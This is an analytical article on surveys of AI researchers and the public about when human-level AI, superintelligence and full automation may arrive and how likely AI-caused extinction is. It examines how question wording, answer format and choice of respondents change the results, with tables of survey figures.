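| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | 2009 | "going beyond the human level" | unstated | unstated | years | 11 expected it by the 2040s, 9 never |
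| Kruel, from 2011 | 37 specialists | professional human-level competence | "vastly superhuman" | unstated | unstated | probability | from 0% to "near certainty" |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 replies from four groups | HLMI (most professions) | "greatly surpasses" | "most professions" | "every human" | probability | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI Fellows | 2016 | "much smarter than" | "practically every field" | "the best human brains" | four boxes | 7.5% chose a date within 25 years, 25% "never" |
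| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | some of 352 authors | HLMI (every task) | "vastly better", in ability or cost | "all professions" | "humans" | probability | 10% within 2 years, 50% within 30 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | some of 738 authors, then 282 of 2,778 | as in 2016 | as in 2016 | as in 2016 | as in 2016 | probability | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | 339 experts | 2025, looking to the end of 2030 | can compete with and surpass | a list of abilities | "the best human minds and workers" | predicted share of votes | 23% of votes for "rapid" |
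| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | the same panel | 2026 | outperforms | 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job | a professional at the 90th percentile | probability, then a year | 80% before 2100; 2050 if it happens |

The last two rows describe machines that could fall well short of superintelligence. Three other surveys covered only machines at or just below the human level, and not how soon far more capable machines would follow. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked when machines would do most human professions as well as a typical person. Ross Gruetzemacher's group asked in 2018 about machines that could do up to 99% of current human tasks, and Baobao Zhang's group asked in 2019 about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

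### Same words, different people

Only two of the surveys in the table asked how likely superintelligence was within 30 years of HLMI, and their overall medians were 50% and 75%. The medians of the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey varied more, from 50% to 90%, even though all four groups read the same wording.

Comparing group medians with overall medians doesn't establish that the choice of respondents matters more than the wording. An overall median blends groups that disagree, so overall medians tend to lie closer together than the medians of the groups behind them. Small groups also vary more by chance, and two of Müller and Bostrom's groups had fewer than 30 people. Chance could easily explain the differences among three of the groups, but it is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap between the AGI group and the most cited authors.

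A fairer comparison leaves out the AGI group, because Grace's team surveyed people who had published ordinary machine-learning papers. The other three groups sent 98 replies, with medians of 50%, 55% and 60%. The median of pooled groups always lies between the lowest and highest group medians, so the median of those 98 replies must be between 50% and 60%. All three of Grace's waves fall in the same range. Including the AGI group is therefore enough to explain the gap between the two surveys, even if the wording made no difference.

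This doesn't prove that the wording made no difference. Grace's team changed several things at once, and the changes should have pushed answers in opposite directions:

| Change from Müller and Bostrom's question | Expected effect on the 30-year probability |
|---|---|
| HLMI must do "every task" instead of most professions | higher, because AI will already be far ahead in many fields |
| Superintelligence must cover "all professions" instead of most | lower |
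| The machine must beat "humans" instead of "every human" | higher |
| "Vastly cheaper" counts as well as "vastly more capable" | higher |
| "Vastly" replaces "greatly" | slightly lower, if it has any effect |

If the phrase "all professions" lowered the typical answer by 20 points and the other changes raised it by 20, the two surveys would agree even though the changes had large effects. They would also agree if most respondents skimmed the details and instead answered a simpler question, such as whether a big leap is likely within a generation of human-level AI.

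The year of the survey seems to matter less than the wording. In Grace's surveys, the median moved only ten points in seven years when the wording stayed the same. That comparison is imperfect, since AI Impacts reports that the team changed the order and flow of the questions for 2023.

To measure the effect of wording alone, a surveyor has to split one sample at random and give each group a different version of the question. The groups then differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. None of the surveys in the table did this for superintelligence, though Grace's team did it for related questions.

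### Supplying years or supplying probabilities

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to either the fixed-probabilities framing, which asked how many years it would take to reach given probabilities, or the fixed-years framing, which asked for the probability within given numbers of years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the combined forecast of the 875 people who gave years reached a 50% chance in 2040, 17 years after the survey. The combined forecast of the 837 people who gave probabilities reached 50% in 2057, 34 years after the survey.

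The question format moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the published date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

Some of the difference in answers could come from the analysis. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgment. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so that date depends on the type of curve the analyst fits to her answers.

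The effect also appears without fitted curves. In the 2016 wave, according to AI Impacts, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing gave 40 years as the time until a 50% chance of HLMI. Respondents in the fixed-years framing put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at a median of 30%. The fixed-years framing also produced later forecasts for most of the tasks and occupations, and the team had seen the same effect when it tested the questions on paid online workers.

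One possible reason is that people asked for the year by which HLMI has an even chance of arriving name the year they expect it, while people asked for a probability start from how far-fetched HLMI sounds. If so, neither format just records a forecast that respondents already had.

### All tasks or all occupations

HLMI requires machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The surveyors asked a smaller random subset of respondents about every *occupation* instead, and called this full automation of labor. These are the years with a 50% chance:

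| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The gap seems to run in the wrong direction. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one, and full automation should come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later. In 2016 the answers differed even more for the near future. The median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

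Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. They suggest it may be a framing effect, meaning that people describe the same expectation differently depending on the question. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the surveyors do. Someone might take a "task" to be a bounded piece of work, such as marking an essay or planning a lesson. Machines could then do every task in a teacher's day but still be unable to run a class for a year, or to notice that a pupil is being bullied and decide what to do about it.

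Another difference between the two versions is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Leaving this out should produce later dates, but it can't explain much of the gap. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which makes about 30% by 2037 if the chance rises steadily. They gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. For the missing assumption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to believe there was a two-in-three chance that a disruption such as a war or pandemic would prevent full automation by 2037 (30% × 1/3 = 10%). Few people think the chance is that high.

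The preceding questions are a more likely explanation for the difference. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents did the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated when that would happen. In 2023 they most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in science (77) and healthcare (56). Many of them therefore had work like their own in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. Someone who has just written that machines won't replace mathematicians for a century would find it hard to answer next that machines could replace everyone in 25 years.

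Some of the answers were inconsistent with each other. In 2016, respondents named an occupation they expected to be automated late. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent put an even chance of automating that occupation 100 years away, but an even chance of automating all occupations only 90 years away. Since "all" includes the occupation they had just named, the second number should be at least as large as the first.

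A rough check supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. At the same rate of progress, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for full automation. The evidence is weak, because one area can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

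Because the task and occupation versions differ in several ways at once, the experiment shows that the whole package has an enormous effect but not which part of it is responsible. For human-level AI, the 2023 article still allows a comparison between wording and its rivals:

| Comparison | Difference in the date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| All occupations or all tasks | 69 years |
| Fixed years or fixed probabilities | 17 years |
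| The 2022 survey or the 2023 survey | 13 years |
| Respondents who took their first degree outside Asia or in Asia | 11 years |

For calendar dates, then, the way of asking made at least as much difference as who answered or when.

### Three questions about extinction

Other changes of wording did very little. Grace's team wrote three versions of a question about whether AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave each respondent one of them. These are the results from 2023:

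| Cause and deadline | Replies | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median jumped from 5% to 10% mostly because respondents tended to give round numbers. The share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, and with samples of this size, that difference could be chance.

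If the difference is real, it reflects a mistake in reasoning. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded some respondents of a danger they hadn't considered. The 100-year limit lowered answers, as it should, but only by six points.

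Another randomized change had no detectable effect. Before asking how much society should prioritize AI safety research, the team showed all respondents four examples of such research. Half the respondents also saw a fifth example, on reducing bias in AI models. The two groups gave nearly identical answers.

These results suggest that researchers respond to the gist of a question and don't adjust much for its finer conditions. That would explain why 5% and 10% recur, but it also gives reason to doubt how precise the answers are. Someone who writes 5% for extinction at any time and 5% for extinction within a century may have concluded that nearly all the danger lies in this century, or may just use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

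### From 2% to one in 30 million

The largest effect of wording appears in answers from people who are not AI researchers. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explains the study. The institute recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

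The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000). This time, people answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first median for AI was 2%, or 1 in 50, so the second was 600,000 times smaller.

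This was not a randomized experiment. The same people answered twice, and they may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high. The researchers also changed the examples and the form of the answer at the same time. Karger mentions a follow-up in which the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people then chose the lowest probability left. Those people seem to have meant "about as unlikely as anything you can name" rather than a specific number.

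People can view the same probability very differently. As Karger recalls it, Lina Khan, who then headed the US Federal Trade Commission, told the *New York Times* that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and put the chance at about 15%. Many people would find a 15% risk of extinction terrifying.

At the time of the interview, nobody at the institute had tried the example odds on superforecasters or experts. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they know the subject and have quantitative training. They also argue that if practice with small probabilities lowered people's estimates, the respondents who had thought most about AI risk should have given the lowest ones. Those respondents' median on the extinction questions was 9%, higher than the 5% for those who had thought about it little. But people who are already worried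 about AI probably spend more time thinking about it, a point made elsewhere in the article, so this difference doesn't show that examples would have no effect on experts.

### Which effects reach the superintelligence question

The answer format is the most likely to matter, because its effect has gone in the same direction in every wave. Both lag questions about superintelligence used the fixed-years format, which produces later estimates. In Grace's latest results, a straight line from 10% at two years to 60% at 30 years crosses 50% after about 24 years. If the team had instead asked how many years after HLMI there would be a 50% chance of superintelligence, and this format had halved the answer as it did for HLMI, the result would have been about 12 years. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, but changing the format would probably have produced an earlier estimate.

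Question format also affects attempts to convert the lags between HLMI and superintelligence into calendar dates. Müller and Bostrom asked about HLMI in the format that gives earlier dates and about superintelligence in the format that gives later dates, so any calculation that combines the two sets of answers mixes opposite biases.

The gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations might partly carry over to superintelligence, because Grace's team defined HLMI by tasks but superintelligence by professions. If the word "profession" itself makes people expect slower progress, asking about machines vastly better at "all tasks" would have produced a probability above 60%, even though doing all tasks is at least as hard. If the list of individual jobs caused the gap, there is less reason to expect one for superintelligence, because the published question has no such list before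 it.

Adding a 100-year deadline to an extinction question that had none made little difference to the answers, although it is logically a big change. Replacing "greatly surpasses" with "vastly better" therefore probably made little difference too. The same may even be true of replacing "most professions" with "all professions", which is also a big change logically.

Giving respondents example odds could hardly change the 30-year answers by orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks superintelligence is more likely than not within 30 years won't switch to one in a million after reading the odds of being struck by lightning. Example odds could change the two-year answers more. In 2016 a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and someone who writes 1% when asked for a percentage might mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The median of 10% could also fall if many people write 10% as a polite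 way of saying "no".

A survey could easily test the effect of wording by giving each half of its respondents a different version of the question. Müller and Bostrom's 30-year answers had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. If the 2023 answers varied as much, splitting the 282 people who got the superintelligence question that year into two halves would reliably reveal a difference of about 12 points between the averages. Asking all 2,778 respondents would have made it possible to detect a difference of about four points.

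### Whether the averages still inform

Karger considers but rejects the conclusion that, given such effects, "we should just throw out all these numbers". He points out that people make decisions based on guesses about unlikely events all the time, so it is worth learning which ways of asking produce better guesses. Researchers can test that on questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from a bee sting. Until they know which ways work better, he suggests treating the method of asking as one more source of uncertainty.

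Grace and colleagues concede that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question produce large changes in the answers, even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. But they also say that averages of many noisy predictions can still be relatively accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology and its past progress better than almost anyone.

Averaging many answers partly cancels out errors that differ from person to person, such as when some respondents are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. It doesn't remove a framing effect, which pushes most people the same way. Surveying 2,778 researchers instead of 352 therefore makes the published date more precise, but no less dependent on how the question is worded.

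Averaging across wordings would help more. Grace's team does this for the two answer formats, combining results of 17 and 34 years into a published figure of 24. The average is better than relying on either format, though there is no evidence that the truth lies between them. The team doesn't average the dates for HLMI (2047) and full automation (2116), and a date halfway between them wouldn't mean much.

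Differences in wording make the surveys a poor guide for anyone who needs a date to plan around. A pension fund would make very different plans for 2047 and 2116. But the surveys do show that researchers' expectations changed, because the forecasts moved even when the wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Even the more cautious question format gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

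A result is also more trustworthy if it stays the same when the wording changes. In both lag surveys, the median estimate in every group and wave was a 5% to 15% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and at least a 50% chance within 30 years. This pattern held across different respondents, different years and two sets of definitions. But both surveys asked about the same two periods, so they don't show whether it would hold under the change of format that halved the estimated wait for HLMI.
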